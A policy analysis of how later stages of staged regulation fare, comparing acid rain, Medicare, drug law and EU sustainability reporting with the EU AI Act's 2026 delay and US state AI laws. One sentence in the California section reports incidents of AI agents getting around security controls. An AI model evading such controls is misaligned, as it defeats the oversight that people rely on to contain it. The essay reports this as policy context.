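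The companies that had to report bore most of the cost, but the first wave also affected their suppliers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the rules, refers to evidence that suppliers, including small ones, were receiving disproportionate requests for information. Many companies therefore faced costs before their own wave began, and so did some that the law would never have covered. The rules mainly benefited investors and members of the public who wanted the information, and few of them would have noticed if a particular company had not reported.

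The law set start dates for the later waves, so they would have begun without another vote. The EU first postponed the second wave to the 2027 financial year and then removed most of the companies in it. Under the final text, which the Council approved on February 24, 2026, a company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. The consultancy Nexio Projects estimates in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) that this removed about 80 per cent of the companies previously covered. MyBusinessFuture's *CSRD Post-2026* (2026) gives the same share but also reports a fall from 50,000 companies to 5,000, which would be 90 per cent.

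The cut also exempted some companies in the first wave. A company with 600 employees that reported on 2024 no longer has to report from the 2027 financial year, and its government may also exempt it for 2025 and 2026. A company with 2,000 employees and turnover of €300 million is exempt too, because the rules now cover only companies that exceed both the employee and turnover limits. Companies that had already paid to set up their reporting evidently did not defend the rules strongly enough to prevent the cut.

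The EU also dropped a planned move to stricter audits. Auditors were to start with "limited assurance", which means checking that nothing suggests the report is wrong. The Commission could then have adopted standards for "reasonable assurance", a fuller audit, by October 2028. The 2026 directive removes the fuller audit to spare companies the cost, and postpones the deadline for limited assurance standards from October 2026 to July 2027. It also cancels the planned reporting standards for individual industries.

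Experience justified only part of this retreat. Legislators could learn about the burden on suppliers from the first wave, and they addressed it directly by letting companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse requests that go beyond a voluntary standard. But they dropped most of the second wave mainly because reporting is expensive and because the largest companies have the greatest impact and can best afford to report, both of which they could have known in 2022. The Commission must now review whether the new scope is right, and may consider an extension with simpler reporting. An extension would need a new law, so the default now favours companies that do not want to report.

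### American drug law

The 1906 Food and Drugs Act did not require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe before they sold it. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the act, recommended replacing it completely. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the law that followed, says the replacement bill stalled in Congress for five years.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *Time Line*, a chronology of drug regulation. The company had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", a term reserved for medicines containing alcohol, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. Congress then strengthened the drug provisions of a pending food and drug bill and passed it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938.

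From then on, manufacturers had to apply to the FDA and show that a new drug was safe. They paid for the testing, while the patients it protected could not know that it had protected them. An application still succeeded automatically if the FDA did not act within a set period, which favoured manufacturers when officials were slow. Companies kept developing drugs under the requirement and had filed about 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III*.

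The 1938 act did not schedule a further stage. Much of the next law came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry, but Congress passed it only after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug off the American market. The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone, which extended the stricter standard to older products.

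The main new duty in 1962 concerned effectiveness, even though thalidomide had shown that a drug could be dangerous. Alarm over thalidomide helped Congress pass a reform that the hearings had already prepared, much as the deaths in 1937 helped revive a bill introduced four years earlier. These events support the advice to have a bill ready before an incident. They also show how long supporters may wait without a scheduled stage, since the second law came 32 years after the first, and the third came 24 years after the second. Histories of drug law tend to mention the disasters that led to new laws, so they are little help in judging how often a disaster changes nothing.

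### Which differences go with survival

| Later stage | If legislators did nothing | Costs | Likely organised supporters | Visible harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain, Phase II | It would start | Free, tradable allowances; far below forecast | Holders of banked allowances | Damage to lakes and forests | Started on time |
| Acid rain, lower cap | No change | Tradable | Holders of banked allowances | Illness and deaths, visible mainly in statistics | Bill failed; court struck down the regulation |
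| Medicare benefits | They would phase in | Surtax of up to $800, due before most benefits | Few; many groups for the elderly welcomed repeal | High medical bills for a minority | Repealed |
| Sustainability reports, later waves | They would start | Each company paid its own; suppliers also affected | Auditors and some investors | None that stood out | Postponed, then cut by 80–90% |
| Drug laws of 1938 and 1962 | No change | Manufacturers paid for testing | Few; patients were hard to organise | Deaths and birth defects | Passed after disasters |

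Legislators had scheduled three of these steps to take effect by default, but only Phase II of the acid rain programme survived intact. Scheduling a step was therefore not enough to protect it. The unscheduled steps went ahead only after a disaster, or failed despite very good evidence for them. A shorter wait did not help either. Phase II survived the ten years between enactment and its starting date, while the Medicare benefits lasted less than a year and a half.

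Tradable permits help explain why the acid rain rules survived, but they do not guarantee that a policy will last. "The Durability of Carbon Cap-and-Trade Policy" (Barry Rabe, *Governance*, 2016) reports that many American states that had committed to trading schemes for carbon emissions later withdrew. Permit trading would also be hard to apply to most AI duties. One power station can cut an extra ton of emissions on behalf of another because the two tons do roughly the same damage, but an extra audit of one developer's model does not make a rival's model safer.

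In all three scheduled cases, the fate of the later stages matches the news about costs during the first stage. Sulphur dioxide turned out to be cheaper to control than companies had feared. The Medicare surtax was set to collect more than Congress had projected, and sustainability reporting burdened companies that the law did not cover. This fits the idea that people judge the next stage by what they learn during the first. But the pattern was noticed after the fact in only three cases, and the railways were a large part of the reason sulphur dioxide was cheap to control.

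Organised beneficiaries can protect the first stage of a law without bringing about the next. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that the Medicare programme of 1965 became a great political success but did not lead to cover for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would. Pensioners had a strong reason to defend their own insurance and much less reason to campaign for anyone else's. An AI law that wins loyal supporters in its first stage could have the same problem if the next stage mainly helps other people.

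These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often later stages survive. Even if the three scheduled cases were a random sample, one success in three would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 per cent for the survival rate. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four features in the table, which could combine in 16 ways if each were either present or absent.

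No systematic study across fields appears to count how many scheduled later stages take effect. Patashnik compares selected reforms, and Rabe's study of carbon trading compares several states and provinces without giving a general rate. Lilliestam and colleagues' work on carbon taxes comes closest, but most of the governments it covers had no plan to raise a low tax later, so it does not give a survival rate either. Calculating one would require a list of every law that scheduled a later stage, including those whose later stage took effect without anyone writing about it.

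## How the European Union's staged AI Act has fared

Like the second phase of the acid rain programme, the strictest stage of the EU's AI Act had a starting date in the statute. An amendment postponing that stage took effect six days before it was due to start.

### The timetable before and after

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that would start over the following three years.

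| Stage | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring, and a duty to train staff in AI | 2 February 2025 | Started on time; staff training duty later softened |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Started on time |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2026 |
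| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules are the most extensive in the Act. A company that sells a high-risk system must check the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. It must also assess whether the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market.

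These rules reach far more companies than the earlier stages did. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to the few developers above the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposed amendment, implies that about 7,400 companies develop high-risk systems. The Commission started from 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it, and that the rules affect a tenth of those developers.

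### How the EU passed the delay

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the technical standards that companies were waiting for. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were available, and to AI built into products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

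Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, turned these two final deadlines into fixed starting dates. Members of Parliament wanted to give companies certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement on its negotiating position. But the change ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from June 2027 if the Commission had confirmed the standards in December 2026.

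Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one on 7 May.

| Vote in the European Parliament, 2026 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead committees, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Final text, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

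Support among those taking part fell from 89 per cent in March to 65 per cent in June. Nearly all the lost votes became abstentions, and the reason is not clear from the totals alone. The Council announced its approval on 29 June without giving a vote count, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What legislators kept, cut and added

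Legislators rejected some of the cuts the Commission had proposed. Under the Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a high-risk field, because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The company must still register the system in a public database, a requirement the Commission wanted to end. The Commission estimated that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. Civil society groups campaigned for registration, and the final law keeps a simpler form of it. The law also lets companies use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary, a condition the Commission had proposed to relax.

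The amendment did give smaller firms relief. The Act already offered small and medium-sized companies simpler documentation and special consideration when regulators set fines, and the amendment extends these benefits to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest.

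Some changes permanently reduce what the high-risk stage will cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the amendment, stops treating AI in a regulated product as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance. It also moves AI in machinery to the EU's machinery rules, where the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

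The delay will exempt some products even after the rules start in December 2027. A company that has already sold at least one unit of a high-risk system by then can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged, while a similar tool first sold in January 2028 would have to comply. The 16-month delay extends this exemption to products launched during those months and gives companies a reason to launch early. Many of these exemptions may be short, because AI products change often.

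The same law also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and others that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. Legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, within nine months of first appearing in the legislators' negotiating positions. As with American drug law, harm to identifiable victims led legislators to add a new duty quickly, even while they were relaxing others.

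### Objections to costs that companies had not yet paid

In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying would cost a company at most about €10,000 per high-risk system if it already followed standard business procedures. Some systems would also need outside verification, costing another €3,000 to €7,500. In its 2025 working document, the Commission acknowledged that no reliable figures existed for actual costs because most of the Act did not yet apply.

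Other estimates are much higher, partly because they include companies that start with fewer procedures in place. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the original cost study, estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system avoids most of this. The German AI Association put annual operating costs at €300,000, according to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. The small firms that now qualify for simplified quality management therefore probably had the most reason to fear these costs.

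To find out how much the missing standards would add to costs, the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. It concluded that costs would rise by an average of 34 per cent, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The survey is a weak basis for a forecast because only 44 companies responded, and the percentages suggest that either 15 or 30 of them answered this question. The average also appears to count the 40 per cent who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 per cent.

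The first two stages dealt with banned practices and general-purpose models, so most companies facing the high-risk rules, unlike the losers in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, had not yet experienced the costs of those rules. While preparing to comply, they had learned mainly that the standards and authorities they needed were not ready.

Many companies also did not know whether the rules would apply to them. In a Commission consultation, 52 companies developing AI named uncertainty about the Act's scope as an obstacle. This identity uncertainty did not help the later stage. In the model, it helps a reform because those who are unsure have some chance of gaining, but a company with a 10 per cent chance of having to spend €10,000, and no prospect of a benefit, expects to lose €1,000. It has a reason to support a delay even if it will probably never have to comply.

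The duty to train staff in AI is different because it had applied to companies since February 2025. In the same survey, 54 per cent said that unclear requirements had caused them extra costs, although they already trained their staff. The European Commission proposed to lift the duty from companies altogether and expected this to save €222.75 million, more than half of the total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million forecast in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Legislators kept a softer duty, under which companies must support staff training but no longer have to ensure a "sufficient" level of knowledge. Experience of an early stage therefore led to changes in that stage's own rules.

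The starting date in the statute did not prevent a delay to the high-risk stage, because the EU had the majorities to pass one in eight months. But the date probably affected the bargaining. If negotiations had failed, the rules would have taken effect in August 2026 without the standards, so companies that wanted a delay needed a quick agreement. That gave leverage to legislators who wanted something in return, which may help explain why registration was kept and the new ban passed.

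### Four explanations for the delay

Europe's standards bodies missed the 31 August 2025 deadline for technical standards that the Commission had requested in May 2023. Companies can comply without the standards, but following them gives a legal presumption of compliance and sometimes spares a company an outside assessment. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) judged that the lack of standards and final guidance was making the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. In the Commission's consultation, 77.5 per cent of companies developing AI named these gaps as their main difficulty. But missing standards cannot explain why the EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component or softened the staff training duty.

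Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the bodies that would enforce the Act. Several said they lacked money and could not compete with private companies for experts. Without these bodies there may be no approved assessors, and a product that needs outside assessment could not go on sale. This explains the delay for AI in regulated products better than the delay for hiring or credit-scoring tools, because biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that may need an approved assessor. The governments that were behind schedule also had votes in the Council, so some of the governments deciding on the delay needed it themselves.

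The evidence of American pressure mostly concerns companies. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the dates that legislators chose. However, the Commission's proposal already included both dates as final deadlines, so the match does not prove that CCIA Europe caused the change. European companies also wanted a delay. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) asked for at least 12 to 24 months on behalf of European AI companies, and the European telecoms industry wanted the rules to wait until a year after the standards were ready. The US government may have applied pressure in private, but the demands from within Europe were enough to explain a delay.

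The remaining explanation is the EU's general drive to cut regulation. National leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, after Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report that regulation was making Europe less competitive. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission proposed ten packages of cuts from February 2025 onward, including the one that reduced sustainability reporting. The drive began well before the standards bodies missed their deadline, and it also explains the changes that late standards don't, such as the relief for mid-sized companies.

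Most plausibly, the drive to simplify made the Commission willing to reopen the Act, and the missing standards gave it a practical reason that many legislators could accept. If the standards had been ready, the EU would probably still have trimmed the Act, but a 16-month delay would have been much harder to defend.

The late standards were a good practical reason for the delay. Legislators could not have known in 2024 how late they would be, and anyone can check that the deadline passed. The other cuts are harder to judge because the Commission did no impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. Its forecast of savings also leaves out any harm that high-risk systems might cause in the extra 16 months, so it cannot show that the delay was worth it.

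### Did Brussels only buy time?

The two members of Parliament who led the negotiations described the result differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that legislators were "pressing the pause button", the European Parliament reported after the final vote. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, emphasised that the amendment preserved the Act's structure.

Raposo agrees that the basic structure survived but sees that as the problem, because the heavy demands on high-risk systems will return when the pause ends. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued by contrast that the changes the Commission proposed went well beyond targeted modification and would weaken protection.

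Silicon Continent's September 2025 essay *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* suggests why the EU chose a pause over repeal. The EU has a small budget and no direct power to tax, so its officials advance their careers by passing laws. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and repeal would require the people who negotiated the Act to admit they were wrong. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, had by then called for the EU to stop and undo the Act, or change it substantially. Draghi wanted to suspend the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood.

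The essay underestimated the chance of a correction, which the Commission proposed two months later. But it observed that the EU's simplification packages tended to extend deadlines and reduce reporting without reopening the substance of a law, which is largely what happened to the AI Act. Postponement suits institutions like these because it gives companies relief without anyone having to disown the law. The incentives that protect the Act from repeal may therefore also expose it to repeated delays.

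### What to watch before December 2027

The last amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. The EU could move faster in an emergency, but if spring passes without a proposal, the high-risk stage will be more likely to start on schedule.

Some of the official help will arrive after that point. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for AI in regulated products, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The second document could appear only three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. Progress on the remaining standards and the number of countries with working authorities will be more useful early signals.

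The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws in a "Digital Fitness Check", and expects to propose further changes in the second half of its 2024–2029 term. Its evaluation of the AI Act is not due until 2029, so any decision in 2027 to cut or postpone the high-risk rules would again be based on expected costs.

How companies prepare could matter as much as what officials do. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Suppose a company can prepare a system early for €10,000 or at the last minute for €15,000, and pays nothing if the EU postpones the rules again. It can expect to save money by waiting if it thinks the chance of another delay is greater than one in three. If many companies wait, they will be unprepared in late 2027 and will have a stronger case for another delay. The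 AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, could weaken this incentive by regularly publishing how many companies are ready, and the Commission could state early in 2027 that it will not propose another postponement.

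## How staged AI rules have fared in the United States

American legislators have cut back AI laws even earlier than the EU did. Colorado replaced its 2024 act, and New York rewrote its 2025 act, before any company had to comply with either. But Illinois has adopted the yearly audits that California dropped, and California is considering stricter duties than those its governor vetoed in 2024.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

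Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at a school. All its duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations" and asked industry to help adjust it before that date, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. A month later, Polis joined the attorney general and Senator Robert Rodriguez, one of the act's sponsors, in publicly promising to revise it. The promise gave businesses covered by the act a reason to put off preparing for it.

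A bill to revise the act failed in the spring of 2025. Polis called a special session in August, but negotiators could not agree on how far developers should be liable when their systems produce biased results. The legislature settled for moving the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. Real estate agents, as well as technology companies, pressed for the delay. The Colorado Association of REALTORS sent staff to testify for it and counter witnesses who wanted to keep the February date, according to its *2025 Special Legislative Session Update* (2025).

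A working group that Polis had appointed then drafted a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The replacement is based on notices. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played and how to ask for a human review. Developers must give businesses that use their products documentation of the products' limits and known harmful uses. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) lists these duties and a right to cure, which gives a company 60 days to correct most violations before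 the attorney general can seek a penalty.

The 60-day right to cure expires in 2030. Rodriguez told Colorado Politics, in *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), that this expiry date was the only change he had asked for. It tightens the law slightly, and because the date is in the statute, companies that want to keep the right will need a new act. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist in the working group, already objects that start-ups founded later should have the same right.

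Colorado postponed the main duties in its AI law, then weakened them in a replacement law. Businesses are asking for more time under the replacement too. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked the attorney general to delay the rules until twelve months after the final version is published, provide a grace period, or at least phase in the duties, starting with human review (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

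### Who had learned what the Colorado act would cost

The act's duties never took effect, so nobody had paid for ongoing compliance. But some organisations, including the state itself, had found while preparing that they would have to pay for it.

In 2024 the legislature's nonpartisan staff concluded that Colorado's AI act needed no new money, because they read its definition more narrowly than the state's courts did. The courts thought the act might cover any work that a computer did without a human, and had asked for $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *Final Fiscal Note*, 2024).

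KOAA's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the state estimated its agencies would need between $2.5 million and $5 million, and the courts had raised their own estimate to at least $1.4 million. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, was stunned. The legislature's staff later said the estimates changed because they had assumed in 2024 that the act would not reach the state's existing computer systems, but many ordinary software products had since added generative AI. An agency could therefore come under the act without deciding to buy an AI system.

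Polis cited high costs to the state, local governments and businesses as a reason for reopening the act, although even $5 million was only about 0.4 per cent of the $1.2 billion budget shortfall that the same special session had to close. Roger Gose, who represented school administrators in the working group, also complained that small and medium-sized districts lacked the money and staff to comply, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

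Before the reform began, identity uncertainty, in Fernandez and Rodrik's sense of not knowing who will gain or lose, was disappearing only for those who stood to lose. A school district could work out what an impact assessment would cost, while the labour and consumer groups in the negotiations had no example of someone the act had helped.

The spread of AI into ordinary software was new, verifiable information that would have justified exempting school districts or narrowing the list of systems. It does not explain why the legislature also dropped large companies' duty of reasonable care. Industry groups had asked Polis to reject the act before he signed it, and no company had since tested what that duty would cost.

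### What the lawsuits added

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

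Work on the replacement began before the lawsuits, which did not cause it. The governor had wanted changes since 2024, and the working group published its draft on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Rodriguez described the final bill as 98 per cent based on that draft.

The pause in enforcement that the attorney general accepted weakened the position of anyone who preferred to keep the original 2024 act. Until April, that act would have taken full effect in June if legislators could not agree. With the pause in place, the stricter duties would not have come into force then even if the talks had failed. The pause also covers any law that amends the 2024 act, and it lasts until the attorney general has finished writing rules and the court has ruled, so enforcement of the replacement may start late as well.

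Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent and the Trump administration's change of direction on AI, according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). Both probably mattered, but as the law's sponsor he had an obvious reason to stress outside forces over the doubts of a governor from his own party.

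### California's return to ideas its governor had vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. Newsom objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size, without enough regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings. The bill's successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

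SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. Late amendments also cut fines and narrowed whistleblower protections, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Under another amendment, developers must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards that stop the model from explaining how to build a weapon.

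California has since added to the law with two acts about auditors, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes both. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law after January 1, 2029 to be registered with the state and meet its standards of independence. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Neither act requires a developer to hire an auditor, but if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court may consider whether the developer had an audit done.

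The two acts create an auditing profession before audits are generally required, so opponents of compulsory audits will find it harder to argue that there are too few qualified auditors. OpenAI supported both acts. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-only regime would add to the differences between jurisdictions (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A day later Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires audits, but only of companion chatbots and only for child safety (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

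On September 18, after a series of incidents in which AI agents got around security controls, Newsom ordered officials to bring forward both auditing acts. The order also set up an expert group to recommend stronger laws. The group's agenda included an emergency shutdown requirement. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this requirement revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

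The recommendations appeared on November 18. They would have the state, rather than each developer, set baseline safety standards, and would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

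These proposals would tighten the rules considerably, but the legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. So far, California has blocked one strict law, passed a weaker one, and added auditing standards without a general audit requirement.

### New York's concessions between passage and the starting date

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 in several ways until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment with its sponsors.

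| | As passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Takes account of the cost of training models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reported | Reported if it leads to death or injury |
| Potentially unsafe models | Developers may not release them | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
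| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days. Much of the rest came from California's SB 53, and the San Francisco Public Press found that the borrowed parts matched that law's text by about 95 per cent. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors, had written the original clause on stolen weights to close what he saw as a loophole in California's law. He said Hochul's office insisted on the California approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

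Gounardes also described heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the talks. One group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Polls put support for the act at 84 per cent, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. But Hochul could veto the act on her own, and New York's rules let her wait until the end of the year to decide, which gave opponents six months to lobby her.

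Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, in return for a promise that legislators would amend it. If they had done nothing by March 19, 2026, the stricter original would have taken effect, so the sponsors could have gotten the law they preferred by breaking that promise. In the models of Martinelli and Tommasi, nobody would trust such a promise. Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, introduced the amendment within three weeks, probably because legislators need a governor's signature on many other bills. Promises between politicians who must keep dealing with each other can evidently be more reliable than they are in the models.

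The amendment also postponed the start to January 1, 2027. New York weakened and delayed the duties after passing them, again before any developer had complied. Gounardes says he intends to try again.

### Connecticut and Utah

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose European branch had lobbied over the EU's delay, opposed the bill at a hearing in March. In May, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reported. The law is a first stage, and it is too early to know how any later stage will fare.

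A bill that fails in one session can be reintroduced in a later one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back next session. Utah's legislators are now also considering mandatory audits, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### A federal reporting rule that one signature ended

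The federal government adopted a first stage before any state did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required developers planning to train models using more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required such reports every quarter.

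President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the first stage before the department had adopted the regulation that would have started the second.

Because Biden created the duty by executive order, Trump could remove it without a vote in Congress. A statute would have lasted longer, since repealing it would have taken majorities in both houses and probably 60 votes in the Senate. A staged plan that begins with an executive order therefore depends on the later stages coming due under the same president, or one who agrees. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

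### Why opponents want a single federal rule

An opponent of stricter AI duties who fights state by state has to win almost everywhere. If ten states each had a 20 per cent chance of requiring audits in any one year, independently of each other, the chance that none would do so in the first year would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Over three years, it would fall to roughly one in 800. A federal law that overrode state rules would settle the matter in one vote. States copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, but an opponent would still benefit from having to win only one vote.

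Opponents of state AI laws have tried to halt them in several ways. In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal preemption (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission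 has no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

None of these actions repealed a state law, but they could discourage a legislature from passing the next one. It would have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit and the loss of federal money. Rodriguez's comments suggest that this happened to some extent in Colorado.

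Industry argues for one national rule on the grounds that companies cannot easily follow dozens of different ones. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, and CCIA supplied those figures as its own assumptions.

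### The FRONTIER Act's move from a ceiling to a floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months. The developers' duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

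This is close to the kind of sunset arrangement that could protect a later stage, because developers who wanted to keep the freeze would have had to accept renewing the audits too. But supporters of state laws thought it was a bad deal. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". According to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

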